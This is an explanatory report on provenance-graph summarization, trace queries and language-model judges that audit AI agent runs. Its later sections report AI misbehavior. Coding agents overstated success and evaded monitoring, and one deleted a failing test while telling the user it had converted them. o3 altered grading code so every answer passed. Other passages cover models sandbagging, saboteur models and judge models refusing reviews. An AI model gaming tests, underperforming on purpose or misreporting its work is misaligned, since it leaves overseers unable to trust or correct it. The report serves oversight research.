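Moreau (2015), in *Aggregation by Provenance Types*, needs no workflow and no list of relevant steps. The method takes a provenance graph and a number k, and merges nodes whose histories look alike up to k steps back. At level 0, a node's type is simply entity, activity or agent, unless the user supplies something more specific. Each further level adds one relation:

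τₖ₊₁ = relation(τₖ).

For example, a run that read a document produced by another run has the level-2 type used(wasGeneratedBy(activity)). A node can have several types at one level, and two nodes share a group only if their types match at every level from 0 to k. The output is a grouped graph with a count on each node and edge.

Applied to the eleven nodes of the original pump purchase, the method gives these groups:

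| k | Groups |
|---|---|
| 0 | Seven data items; four runs |
| 1 | Three items with no recorded source; four items that a run produced; four runs |
| 2 | As for 1, but the requesting run is separate because nothing it read came from another run |
| 3 | As for 2, but the purchase request is separate because it came from the requesting run |

Larger values of k do not change the grouping. The sourcing, approval and payment runs stay in one group because the approval went back to the sourcing run at 10:20. The method ignores times, so this creates a loop, which gives all three runs endless histories of the same kind. If the user supplied each agent's role as a type, the runs would separate at k = 0.

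Moreau found a similar problem in records from CollabMap, a project in which volunteers draw and vote on evacuation routes. The method put some voting and drawing activities in the same group because both kinds used a building and involved a user following a plan, and it had no other information to distinguish them.

Moreau applied the method to six provenance graphs. With k = 2, five of them shrank to between a third and a tenth of their original size, apart from the few agent nodes in some of them. The sixth recorded people editing a document in no fixed pattern and shrank very little. As k rises, the number of groups grows until it levels off. Every node in a simple chain of derivations eventually gets its own group, but some nodes never separate in a workflow that treats several brain images identically. The time needed to compute the types can grow exponentially with k.

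### Summarizing selected parts of the graph

In *Understanding Data Science Lifecycle Provenance via Graph Segmentation and Summarization*, Miao and Deshpande (2018) first help the reader choose what to summarize. Their segmentation method, PgSeg, takes starting items, results and limits, such as a time range or a maximum number of steps. It returns the part of the graph that connects the starting items to the results, along with other items that contributed in a similar way. This can reveal files the reader did not know about.

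In the paper's example, Alice and Bob are training a model to recognize faces. Alice's first version is 70% accurate, her second falls to 50%, and Bob's reaches 75%. Alice asks how Bob's result came from the dataset. The returned segment shows that Bob changed the training settings and did not use her revised model.

A general-purpose graph database was slow to answer this kind of question. Miao and Deshpande stopped its query after 12 hours on a graph of about 100 nodes, while their own methods handled graphs of 50,000 nodes.

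PgSum then combines several segments into one graph. The reader chooses which properties matter, such as the command but not the person who ran it, and how much of each node's surroundings to compare. PgSum can merge two nodes only if they are of the same kind, agree on those properties and have matching surroundings. It labels each edge with the share of segments that contain it:

frequency = segments containing the edge / all segments.

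If 98 of 100 purchases contain an edge from approval to payment, its frequency is 0.98.

Comparing the nodes around each payment helps distinguish split payments from ordinary ones. Each half of a split payment can have the same kind of history as an ordinary small payment, so Moreau's method may group the halves with ordinary payments when it compares only their histories. Miao and Deshpande point out that Moreau's method also ignores how many connections a node has. PgSum can distinguish an approval that led to two payment runs from one that led to a single run.

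PgSum also requires every path in the summary to match a path in at least one segment. Finding the smallest such summary is PSPACE-complete, which is thought to be harder than even the hardest problems in NP, whose answers can be checked quickly. PgSum therefore uses a stricter test for merging nodes, which may leave the summary larger than necessary but never adds a false path.

On artificial data, PgSum's summaries were about half the size of those from pSum, an existing method that Miao and Deshpande adapted for comparison. PgSum's summaries worked best when the segments followed a stable routine, and were less compact when the order of steps varied or there were more kinds of activity. Miao and Deshpande used artificial data because real records from data science teams were hard to obtain. They did not test whether people understood the summaries.

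### Hiding part of a graph

Organizations also group nodes to keep details from outsiders. *ProvAbs* (Missier, Bryans and colleagues, 2014) takes a provenance graph, rules that give each node a sensitivity score, and a recipient's clearance level. It merges the nodes that are too sensitive for that recipient and returns a graph that still follows the W3C rules.

Keeping the graph valid can mean merging more nodes than the user chose. Suppose the firm wants to merge the purchase request and the order. (This example leaves out the 10:20 copy of the approval.) The sourcing run used the request and produced the order, so it would appear both to use and to produce the new node. ProvAbs avoids this loop by adding the sourcing run to the group. But the sourcing run also used the supplier's quote, and the W3C vocabulary has no "used" relation between two data items, so ProvAbs adds the quote as well.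 The group now contains four nodes instead of two, and it hides the quote, which may be the document an investigator most wants to see.

Missier and colleagues measure this side effect with a score for residual utility. The owner gives each node a value, and the score is

total value of nodes that survive / total value of nodes that nobody asked to merge.

Nine of the eleven nodes should have survived here, and seven did. If all nodes count equally, the score is 7/9, or 78%. If the quote counts ten times as much as any other node, the score falls to 7/18, or 39%.

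Missier and colleagues designed the method to avoid adding relationships that are not in the original graph. Cheney and Perera object that it achieves this only for single edges. A path of two or more edges may not reflect a real path even if each of its edges reflects a real edge, as with the pump order and the printer's approval. This matters for investigations because a backward trace follows whole paths.

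### Accepting a measured error

If an exact summary is still too large, software can merge more nodes, though this may lose information. *Approximated Summarization of Data Provenance* (2015) describes a method that groups similar sources and measures how much the grouping changes the results of calculations.

Suppose a firm's spending report includes ten invoices from one supplier, worth $10,000 in total, and one invoice for $400 turns out to be false. With the full record, an accountant can remove that invoice and get $9,600. If a summary has merged the ten invoices, the accountant can only keep or remove them all. Keeping them gives the closer answer, which is still $400 too high. Averaging such errors over a set of questions gives a distance between the summary and the original, which a user can weigh against the summary's size. A small distance does not guarantee a good answer to a question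 outside the set.

### Aligning several runs of one task

AgentTrails, the system that reconstructs edges from matching identifiers, also combines several runs of the same task into a joined graph. Wu and colleagues describe each tool call by features such as its tool, the form of its inputs and outputs, its neighbors in the graph and the original sources behind it. The similarity of two calls is

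S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ,

where each s compares one feature on a scale from 0 to 1 and the weights w add up to 1. AgentTrails clusters similar calls and shows each cluster as one node. It also records which runs support each node and edge, and how often. Steps that many runs share appear as large nodes with thick edges, while unusual branches have little support.

The weights can hide important differences. Suppose two payment calls are identical except that only one has an approval among its sources. If that reduces their source similarity to 0.5, and sources have a weight of 0.2, the overall score is still 0.9, so AgentTrails might well merge the calls.

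Joining runs can also create a path that no run followed. If one run goes from search to filter and another from filter to report, the joined graph leads from search through filter to report. AgentTrails colors the edges by run, so a careful reader can notice this, but Wu and colleagues do not describe an automatic check for soundness.

Wu and colleagues demonstrated the joined graph on three runs of a genetics task. The highest-scoring run took a direct route, loading two cancer datasets, filtering and joining them, and analyzing the remaining genes. The lower-scoring runs made extra calls away from this route, which they suggest removing or preventing with better prompts. With only three runs, though, the extra calls may not be the reason for the lower scores.

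The demonstration doesn't measure how often AgentTrails clusters calls correctly or whether the graph helps people. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a principled way to set the weights and have not tested the system on very long traces or large collections.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Can it add a false path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOOM | A workflow, its runs and the steps a reader marks | A view built around those steps | Its design rules this out between marked steps |
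| Aggregation by type | A graph and a depth k | Groups with similar histories, with counts | Yes |
| PgSum | Several segments and the properties to compare | One graph with edge frequencies | No |
| ProvAbs | A graph, sensitivity rules and a clearance level | A valid graph with sensitive nodes merged | Yes, over two or more edges |
| AgentTrails | Several runs of one task | A joined graph showing support from each run | Yes |

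### Typical patterns and single exceptions

Grouping is best at showing what usually happens. Moreau discussed the CollabMap summary with the expert behind its records, and the thickest edges followed the project's normal sequence, in which volunteers identify a building, draw routes, define sets of routes and vote at each stage. Only one person was consulted, and that person already knew the project, so this is weak evidence that a newcomer would understand the graph.

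A summary can also serve as a baseline for later runs. Moreau proposes checking whether today's graph contains only connections that appear in yesterday's summary. This check would detect a new kind of step, but not a change in how often an existing kind occurs. If January's summary contained one split payment, all 60 split payments in June would pass the check. To notice the increase, a reader would have to compare the counts, and the grouping rule would have to keep split payments separate from ordinary ones.

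A single exceptional event may stand out as a thin edge. One such edge in the CollabMap summary led Moreau to discover that when someone voted against a route, the software also recorded a vote against the set that contained it. But a reader can easily remove such an edge while tidying the display. If one purchase in 1,000 skips approval, its branch has a frequency of 0.1%, so hiding everything below 1% removes it. AgentTrails, for example, lets users fade or remove nodes and edges with little support.

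If the rule groups the unapproved payment with the others, the only sign may be a count of 999 approvals beside 1,000 payments. A fraudulent change to the supplier's bank details might leave no sign, because the message and the payment could have the same types and connections as in any other purchase. Wang and colleagues note a similar limit for a view that keeps only the links between claims and evidence, because different runs can produce the same view and so nobody can reconstruct from it how an agent ran.

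None of these studies planted a rare but important event and tested whether readers of the grouped graph could find it.

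## Querying the graph instead of reading it

An investigator who can say exactly what they want to know can query the graph, grouped or not, instead of looking through it. The database returns only the nodes and edges that match the query. In *ProvCards* (2026), for example, one query returns a small graph of just the steps a dataset went through before a check for outliers. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes similar queries for the runs of AI agents, which can return a backward trace, a forward trace or the graph as it stood at an earlier date.

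### Why the queries have to be recursive

A provenance query has to follow a path rather than just look up records that meet a condition, as many database queries do, and the investigator rarely knows how many steps the path will take. In a database made of tables, each extra step requires matching the event table against itself again, so a query written for three steps misses a cause four steps back. A recursive query avoids this by applying the same rule to each item it finds until it finds nothing new.

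Suppose the firm's owner wants to know which documents reached the pump's approval without passing through the sourcing agent. In pseudocode, the query is:

```
answer = empty set

trace(item, before):
    for each edge (source → item, time) with time < before:
        if source is a run by the sourcing agent:
            skip this edge
        if source is a document:
            add source to answer
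        trace(source, time)

trace(approval, 10:16)
```

The last line starts the trace a minute after the approval appeared. The first step back reaches the approval run, which produced the approval at 10:15. The second reaches the order, which the approval run read at 10:00, and adds it to the answer. The trace stops there because the order came from the sourcing run, so the order is the only document in the answer. If the log is complete, the approval agent never opened the supplier's quote and relied on the order for the price.

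Small differences in what the owner means would change the answer. The query finds documents with at least one path to the approval that avoids the sourcing agent, even if other paths go through it. The order counts because it came from the sourcing agent but did not pass through it. If the owner wanted only documents that the sourcing agent had no part in, the query would have to exclude the order, and the answer would be empty. If the approval agent had opened the quote directly at 10:05, the answer would include the quote, even though the quote also reached the approval through the order.

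The time limit gets earlier with every step, which stops the trace from looping. General-purpose query languages can have trouble with this rule. Shao, Zou and colleagues (2025) explain in *PROGQL* that Cypher, the language of the graph database Neo4j, generates a whole path before checking such conditions. They traced a file of stolen passwords back nine steps in Cypher and in their own language, ProGQL, which checks the times at each step. ProGQL returned 2,998 edges and Cypher returned 6,600. Shao and colleagues wrote the Cypher version themselves, for an old release of Neo4j, so a Cypher expert might narrow the gap.

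### Query languages for investigators

Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2018) present *AIQL*, a language for searching logs of system calls. They installed it at a research laboratory with 150 computers and asked friendly hackers to break in and steal a database. The investigation started with only the alerts from two automatic detectors. One alert pointed to an outside address receiving unusual amounts of data. The first query found the program sending the data, and the second listed the files this program had used. Most were ordinary library files, but one was a copy of the database. Further queries led back to an email with a malicious spreadsheet.

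The investigation took 27 queries and covered 422 million events. AIQL ran 26 of them in a total of under three minutes, while equivalent queries took 5.9 hours in PostgreSQL, an ordinary database, and 7.5 hours in Neo4j. AIQL was faster partly because it stored each day's events separately, which the other two databases did not do in this test.

These times don't include the analysts' work. They needed four or five rounds of revision to complete a query, so slow answers would have delayed them. Gao and colleagues don't report how many events the queries returned. AIQL can't run the recursive query above, because the investigator has to write out every link in a chain.

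ThreatRaptor, the system Gao, Shao and colleagues present in *Enabling Efficient Cyber Threat Hunting With Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2020), relaxes this restriction. It lets a query match a path of any length between a program and a file, or a path within a set range, such as two to four steps. This helps an investigator who knows both ends of a path but not the helper programs in between. ThreatRaptor can also turn a written description of an attack into a query.

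On 18 attacks, ThreatRaptor's queries took 9.3 seconds on average. They returned 1,425 events, all of which belonged to the attacks, and missed 48 others that did. The number returned for a single attack ranged from 0 to 578. This was an easier test than AIQL's because the descriptions came from people who already knew how the attacks had happened. The queries also used only single steps, so the results don't show how well the longer paths work.

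With ZEBRA, Yang and colleagues let an analyst alternate between searching for a pattern and tracing from what the search finds. They needed six queries to get from 154,353 edges to the 20 that explained a data theft:

1. A search confirmed that a sensitive archive had gone to an unknown address.
2. A backward trace from the archive found the program that had copied it.
3. A search of that trace found the machine the archive came from.
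4. A second backward trace started from the program that had sent the archive out.
5. A search of that trace for the attacker's address found the web server where the break-in began.
6. A forward trace from the web server produced the final graph.

In a ProGQL query, the investigator picks a starting event, adds filters and chooses the weights that rank the edges. The same query can merge the traces from several alerts, keeping either all the edges or only those that the traces share.

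| Step | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Trace back from the compressed password file on the first machine | 154 | 3,117 |
| Keep only edges that also lie on forward traces from the 15 highest-ranked sources | 39 | 86 |
| Do the same from a network connection on the second machine, and merge the two graphs | 124 | 282 |

Of the 282 edges in the merged graph, 37 were steps in the attack.

Shao and colleagues ran ProGQL on 14 attacks, searching an average of 18.6 million events for each. The queries took 224 seconds on average. The backward traces averaged 171,000 edges before ProGQL reduced them, but one attack accounts for most of that figure, and half the traces had fewer than 30,000. The final graphs had between 6 and 637 edges, averaging 180, and contained every known attack step.

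These results probably overstate how well ProGQL works because the researchers knew what they were looking for. They kept adding sources until all the known attack steps appeared or the graph filled up with irrelevant edges. For the attacks from the DARPA exercises, they searched only the day of the attack. An investigator who doesn't already know the attack steps can't tell when to stop adding sources. The results also depend on the filter. When Shao and colleagues discarded every edge with a weight below 0.5, they lost 43% of the attack steps on average.

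### Questions in plain language

A firm's owner may not be able to write queries like these, but a language model can translate an ordinary question into one. *CypherGuard* (Chen, Ozsoy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that gives the model a list of common mistakes to avoid and corrects anything in the draft query that conflicts with the structure of the database. The system then runs the query and has the model rewrite it if it fails or returns nothing. On a benchmark of questions about general subjects such as films and basketball, a small model answered 31.4% correctly and a strong model 71.76%. With CypherGuard, accuracy reached 88.5% on 2,348 questions.

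Many wrong queries run without an error message. In *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026), all 200 queries that a model wrote were valid, but only 79.5% gave the right answer. Some faulty queries follow an arrow backward and find nothing, and others count things twice. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the question is how many countries Germany has diplomatic relations with. The graph stores each relationship once in each direction, so a query that ignores direction returns a plausible number that is twice the correct one.

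Direction is especially important in provenance, because reversing the arrows turns a backward trace into a forward one. If a query returns nothing, CypherGuard first tries reversing an arrow and keeps the change if it produces a result. This may work well for a graph of films, but in a provenance graph an empty result may be correct. For example, no event in the pump log produced the stock report. If every arrow in the graph had the same label, a reversed query for the report's source could return the run that read the report.

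Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance*, tested a system that answers plain-language questions about provenance records. Its language model receives the field names, a few sample values and some guidelines instead of the full records, so the input doesn't grow with the log. The model writes a line of code, which the system runs and shows to the user along with the result.

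The first test had 20 questions about a simple mathematical workflow. Two language models acted as judges, scoring each query from 0 to 1 by comparing it with one that a person had written. The best models were GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4. Both scored about 0.97 with one judge, while with the other GPT-4 scored 0.91 and Claude Opus 4 scored 0.94. GPT-4 had scored only 0.06 before it received the field names, examples and guidelines.

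Those scores are probably too high for new questions, because Souza and colleagues revised the guidelines during testing until they were satisfied. Both models are old, though, and newer ones would probably do better. Questions about data flow and task order caused more errors than questions about where tasks ran. Typical errors included looking for the lowest task number when the question called for the earliest time. The system keeps its records in a table, which doesn't suit long paths, so Souza and colleagues left those for future work. Their results therefore don't show whether a model could write the recursive query for the pump's approval.

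### Writing a query and interpreting its result

Souza and colleagues also had a scientist ask ten questions during a chemistry calculation on a supercomputer. Eight answers were correct or partly correct. Two of the mistakes show why it matters which part of the work the model does.

When the scientist asked how many atoms the original molecule had, the system answered 81 instead of 9 because it also counted the atoms in all the fragments. Someone who reads the code can find this kind of mistake, correct it and run the query again. When the scientist asked for the lowest bond energy, the system found the right number but labeled it kilojoules instead of kilocalories, which made the energy about four times too small. The record contained no unit, so the model had guessed one. Running the query again would not have fixed this mistake, because the query had already returned the right number.

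If a model only writes the query, a second person can check its work, because the same query on the same log should give the same answer. If the model also describes the result, the reader has to check the description against the result, which takes time when the result is a graph of 282 edges.

Checking a query takes some skill, but a specialized language keeps the query short. The longest AIQL query for the database theft had 109 words, compared with 432 for its equivalent in SQL, the standard language for databases made of tables. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) describes a test of whether language models can explain queries in ordinary words and point out their faults. Such explanations could help people who can't read the code, but those people would again be relying on a model's interpretation. If a query covers only films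 released after 2000, for instance, and the explanation leaves out the date, the user will misunderstand the answer. It is safer to run the query on a purchase for which the user already knows the answer.

### What a query can miss

*GraphRAGProv* (2026) points out that a query may run correctly and still not answer the user's question. Suppose the owner wants to know whether agents are avoiding the second approval required for payments above $5,000. A query for payments above that amount without a second approval returns nothing if the agents have split them into smaller ones. The owner would have to search for payments to the same supplier that add up to more than $5,000, and would probably do so only if they already suspected splitting.

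An empty answer may also mean that the query doesn't match how the event was recorded. ThreatRaptor's queries returned nothing for two of the 18 attacks, although the logs contained five events from those two attacks. A looser search, which tolerates small differences in names and structure, found these events in about one minute for the first attack and 12 minutes for the second. But for eight of the other attacks, the looser search had not finished after an hour.

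Sometimes the log itself is incomplete. Gao and colleagues had to leave out data from two of the DARPA monitoring systems because one log was missing and the other lacked details such as file names. In a log without file names, a search for a stolen file by name would find nothing. Before concluding that the approval agent never opened the quote, the owner should check that the log shows other documents the agent certainly did open. NovaFabric labels each edge as observed or inferred, which lets an auditor distinguish recorded links from reconstructed ones but doesn't help with links that are missing altogether.

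The investigator also needs some reason to start looking. The tests of AIQL, ThreatRaptor and ProGQL all began with an alert, a description of the attack or a known suspicious event. A query for unusual activity needs less to go on, but like a ranking by rarity, it can miss gradual change. AIQL's first query in the database theft compared the average amount of data per transfer in a one-minute window, a, with the amounts in the two windows before it, b and c. It reported a program if

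a > 2(a + b + c)/3, which is the same as a > 2(b + c).

If b and c are equal, a has to be more than four times as large as either. The same rule applied to monthly counts of split payments would never flag a practice that grew by 10% a month. Someone would also have to think of counting split payments first.

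## Language models that read traces for people

A database query returns only what somebody thought to ask for. A language model can follow a looser instruction, such as "list anything odd about these purchases", and apply it to a whole trace. Researchers use the term "judge model" for a model that labels, rates or summarizes a trace. A judge model reads far faster than a person but can make mistakes, so its usefulness depends on how often it is right and how easily a reader can check its output.

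### How Transect describes a long run

Transect is open-source software from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Pilditch and colleagues designed it to turn a long transcript into a timeline that a person can read.

Transect first numbers the turns in the run, where a turn is one output by an agent. Everything else in the report, including token counts and messages from a human operator, appears on the same axis of turns. The axis shows only the order of events, so neighboring turns may be a second or a day apart.

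Programs called scanners then go through the transcript. Some extract facts from the log without using a language model. These scanners count the tokens in each turn and find every context compaction, operator message and sub-agent launch. They can't recover anything the log omits, such as a failed tool call.

Other scanners use judge models. The main one divides the run into phases that the user defines in advance, such as searching the literature or fixing errors. Fixed categories let users compare several runs of the same task, but if an agent does something that fits none of them, the judge can at most choose "none of the above". If a firm's categories were sourcing, approving and paying, a judge would probably label a split payment as paying, without noting that it was split.

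By default, this judge receives the tool names and at most 300 characters each of an agent's message and reasoning. Another scanner labels the sub-agents, normally from their instructions alone, so a sub-agent told to survey the literature gets a literature-survey label even if it spent the whole run fixing broken code.

A judge may give different answers to the same question, so Transect can run one model several times, or several models once each, and take the most common label. With a single model, it can also run a second round of checks on labels for which the judge's stated confidence or the agreement between passes is below 0.6, and on a random sample of the others. The checking model sees the first answer, so its opinion isn't independent. Pilditch and colleagues stress that even full agreement doesn't show that a label is correct, because every pass may repeat the same mistake.

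Each label has source links to the exact transcript turns it describes, so a reader who doubts the label can open them. A judge model also writes a headline and a short summary for each phase. The agreement figures cover only the labels, so a phase on which every pass agreed may still have a faulty summary.

### A research project with 79 sub-agent launches

In Pilditch and colleagues' 13-million-token run, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to develop a new machine-learning method and write a paper about it. The main agent made 554 tool calls and launched sub-agents 79 times, and the sub-agents produced 89% of the tokens. A human operator sent 57 messages, and the main agent's context was compacted eight times.

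In the timeline, the agent first spent a long stretch mostly sorting out permissions and tools, with frequent help from the operator. It then built and tested its method, and finally wrote and reviewed the paper. Transect's count of newly processed tokens, which includes input and output, shows that the effort was uneven.

| Activity | New tokens |
|---|---|
| Reviewing its own paper | 7.8 million |
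| Writing the paper | 2.9 million |
| Engineering unrelated to the research | 2.2 million |
| Developing ideas for a solution | 22,000 |

Only two of the main agent's 580 outputs were labeled as forming hypotheses. The agent may have formed few hypotheses, or the judge may have missed some, because each output received a single label and a hypothesis can appear in passing. Someone reading the whole transcript could easily overlook this absence. With the timeline, a reviewer can notice it in minutes and then check the turns where hypotheses ought to appear.

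The judge in this example was also Claude Opus 4.7. It labeled each output five times and gave the same label every time for 474 of the 580 outputs, or 82%. This shows the judge was fairly consistent, but checking its accuracy would require comparing its labels with those of human experts.

The judge read each output in full, together with up to three outputs before and after it. This context is enough to recognize debugging, but not to connect events that are far apart. In the example of the fraudulent bank details, the message and the payment eight hours later would almost certainly have fallen in different windows, and each would have looked routine.

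A separate scanner covered some of these distant connections by following files between agents. It found 922 cases where one agent session read a file that another had written, about two thirds of them involving the folder that held the paper. Like the "used" edges of a provenance graph, these records don't show whether the agent acted on what it read. Rules and a judge model together could assign a purpose to only 364 of the 922.

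### Docent and model-written attack reports

Docent, from the research organization Transluce, also uses language models to explore transcripts. According to Pilditch and colleagues, Docent helps people search transcripts interactively, whereas Transect applies a saved set of categories and settings to every run of a task. The example given for Transect describes one very long run in detail. Transluce has used Docent to look for particular behaviors in thousands of shorter runs.

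*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports on 8,600 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. Zhang's team looked for agents that overstated their success and for agents that weakened monitoring or review without permission. The team gave the model Claude Fable a rough description of each behavior and some annotated examples. The model then drafted detailed instructions for a judge, which the team edited by hand. For each session, the judge recorded whether the behavior was present, whether the decision was difficult and whether the case was severe, meaning blatant or seriously harmful.

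In SWE-chat, a public collection of such sessions, the judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions and severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9%. One agent that had to convert a set of tests deleted one that kept failing. It mentioned the deletion in its reasoning but told the user it had converted the tests. In sessions from Transluce's own staff, the rates were 0.1% and zero.

In computer security, a judge can work from a provenance graph instead of a transcript. Software first reduces the backward trace (SPARSE kept 113 edges on average), and a language model then describes the remaining edges in ordinary sentences.

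The analysts whom Goyal and Bates interviewed worry that a model will invent details. These are sometimes easy to find, since every program, file and address in the model's report should match a node. Interpretations are harder to check. Suppose the graph shows that a program read a password file and then sent data to an outside address. A report that the program "stole the passwords" claims more than the graph shows, because the graph doesn't record what the program sent. The report will also miss any step that the reduction removed, and the remaining edges won't show that anything is missing.

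AgentTrails includes a similar assistant for the traces of AI agents. It can look up the inputs and outputs of a tool call, open a merged node to show the runs it combines, and summarize the patterns on the screen. Wu and colleagues keep the assistant from changing the graph, so a mistake in a summary doesn't become a false edge. They demonstrate the assistant but don't measure how accurate its summaries are.

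### How often judges catch misbehavior

Accuracy is easier to measure when people have already labeled the transcripts. In October 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published transcripts of AI agents doing test tasks. Human reviewers had marked misbehavior in some of them. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reran METR's tests with the two judge models that METR had used and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8.

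Hall and Thompson compared how well the judges caught reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a good score without doing the work) and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability, for example to hide a dangerous skill). At a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning that a judge wrongly flagged one in 20 of the transcripts without misbehavior, the best judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

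Some of the reward hacking was easy to recognize. In one case, OpenAI's o3 model had to write a program to solve a programming-contest problem. It found code that the grading program also used and changed that code so that every answer would pass. It explained the plan in its reasoning, and every judge flagged the transcript.

The sandbagging figure comes mostly from staged cases, in which the researchers typically told a model to do badly and then edited those instructions out of its reasoning. A better-prepared model might leave fewer signs. When the UK AI Security Institute tested models trained to imitate weaker ones closely, neither automated tools nor people reading randomly selected transcripts could reliably identify the sandbaggers.

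Language-model judges and people may do better together. Anthropic describes an audit of several models, three of which were saboteurs. Its automated auditor found only one. A person found the evidence against the other two by reading some of the transcripts with the highest automated scores for worrying behavior.

Judge models can also refuse to review transcripts. Hall and Thompson tried Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both models refused. Different wording might have avoided the refusals, but Hall and Thompson kept METR's prompt almost unchanged so that they could compare the results.

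### False alarms when misbehavior is rare

A judge with a 5% false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. If agents misbehave in 1% of 100,000 runs and the judge detects 98% of those cases, it correctly flags 980 runs and wrongly flags 4,950.

| | Runs | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agent misbehaved | 1,000 | 980 |
| Agent behaved well | 99,000 | 4,950 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,930 |

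Only 980 of the 5,930 flagged runs, or about 17%, contain misbehavior. In general, if r is the share of runs with misbehavior, d the share of those that the judge detects and f the false-positive rate,

precision = (r × d) / (r × d + (1 − r) × f).

If agents misbehaved in only one run in 1,000, the judge would flag 98 real cases and 4,995 false ones in 100,000 runs, and precision would fall to about 2%. If they misbehaved in 1% of runs, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1% for half of the flagged runs to contain misbehavior.

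Someone then has to examine the 5,930 flagged runs, which would take one person about three years at an hour each. The judge would still have missed 20 cases of misbehavior. A higher threshold for flagging runs would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real cases. Hall and Thompson conclude that the judges they tested aren't suitable for uses that require catching nearly every case.

A second judge could recheck the flagged runs. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent of the first's, about 960 real cases and 248 false alarms would remain, and precision would rise to about 80%. But both judges may flag the same harmless transcripts. If the second judge repeated half of the first one's false alarms, 2,475 would remain and precision would be 28%.

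Hall and Thompson think judges are much more useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. An analyst who knows the error rates can work backward from the share of runs that a judge flags. In this example the share is 5.93%, so

r = (flagged share − f) / (d − f) = (0.0593 − 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.05) = 0.01.

The answer is correct, but the analyst still doesn't know which runs to blame. The method is also sensitive to small errors in f, the false-positive rate. If the true rate were 4% and the analyst assumed 5%, the result would be slightly below zero, which would suggest that no agent had misbehaved.

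The same problem could affect the figures from Docent. A judge that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless sessions would produce rates like Zhang's even if no agent had done anything wrong. Transluce's own sessions are some evidence against this, since the same judge found almost no severe cases in about 3,600 of them. So its false-positive rate must be very low on that kind of work, though it could be higher on the more varied sessions in SWE-chat.

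### Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

When a purchase by four agents goes wrong and the run is flagged, the firm's owner will still want to know which agent made the decisive mistake and when. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether a judge can answer this. It contains logs of failed multi-agent runs, each labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. *StepFinder* (2026) reports that 126 of the runs come from automatically generated groups of agents and 58 from groups that people designed.

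The first methods identified the right step in 25.5% of the runs in one part of the benchmark and 8.8% in the other. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results when the judge builds a graph before looking for the mistake. One model groups the steps into nodes and adds an edge where a later node reused something from an earlier one in a way that contributed to the failure. Another model starts from a suspicious node and follows the edges backward. It moves the blame to an earlier node only after checking in the original log that the later node's output contains the error described on the edge between them.

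| What Claude Opus 5 received | Right step | Right agent |
|---|---|---|
| The raw log | 46.4% | 67.2% |
| The log, with each agent's consecutive steps grouped | 48.8% | 63.2% |
| Those groups, with edges for influence | 52.0% | 70.4% |
| A graph designed for each run, which the model could explore | 55.2% | 71.2% |

These figures are for the 125 automatically generated runs that Opus 5 could process. Weaker models gained far more from structure than Opus 5 did. Grouping the steps raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 21% to 48%, although the grouped log contained the same text. With the full method, Opus 5 came within three steps of the right answer in 84% of runs, which would often be close enough for a person to find the mistake.

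A provenance graph can help a language model as well as a person, but the benefit for Opus 5 was 11 runs out of 125, and the graph's edges are a model's interpretation of the log. On the 58 runs from groups that people designed, the best configuration found the right step only 29% of the time.

The task has become much easier for single-agent runs. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) uses Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, but leaves out the single-agent runs because scores on them are already close to the maximum. It keeps 1,750 multi-agent runs as a test.

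High scores on this kind of benchmark don't always show that a judge understood the failure. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that naming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time on their test data. In most of those failures, a customer-service agent gave up before finishing, and by convention the step where it gave up was the decisive one. When they replayed 596 failed runs, they could confirm in only 66 that a particular step had made success impossible; in the other 530, no single action had done so.

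Some failures also can't be seen in the text. Naagarajan and Streif asked a fairly small model, Mistral-24B, whether each run had succeeded, and it called 99% of the runs failures. Its confidence scores were no better than chance at separating successful runs from failed ones. Success depended on the final state of a database, and an agent could end a successful run and a failed one with the same polite message.

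TRAIL, another benchmark, tests whether a model can find every error in a trace, not just the decisive one. People marked 841 errors of about 20 kinds in its 148 traces. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4 reading a whole trace at once with a system that uses the same model to examine each model call and tool call separately. The system also checks for problems that only appear across several calls, such as pointless repetition.

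| Share of reported errors that matched a human label | Research questions | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Right place, whole trace at once | 29% | 7% |
| Right place, one call at a time | 82% | 86% |
| Right place and kind, whole trace at once | 15% | 1% |
| Right place and kind, one call at a time | 62% | 64% |

Reading everything at once worked worst on the software repairs, which had the longest traces. Nearly a quarter of those traces didn't fit in GPT-5.4's context. The comparison comes from Deepchecks, a company with its own evaluation product. The scores also measure precision, so they don't show how many of the marked errors each method missed.

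In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) instead measured the share of TRAIL's marked errors that a judge found, so their results aren't comparable with Deepchecks'. Their system, Sauron, scored higher than TRAIL's own judge and a strong rival on all three measures. One model searches the trace and the final files for evidence and must cite where it found each fact. A separate step checks each fact against its cited source, and Sauron accepts a verdict only if the confirmed facts support it. In one example, an agent's report put a user's Amazon spending at $1,147, but the account data in the trace showed $1,832.48.

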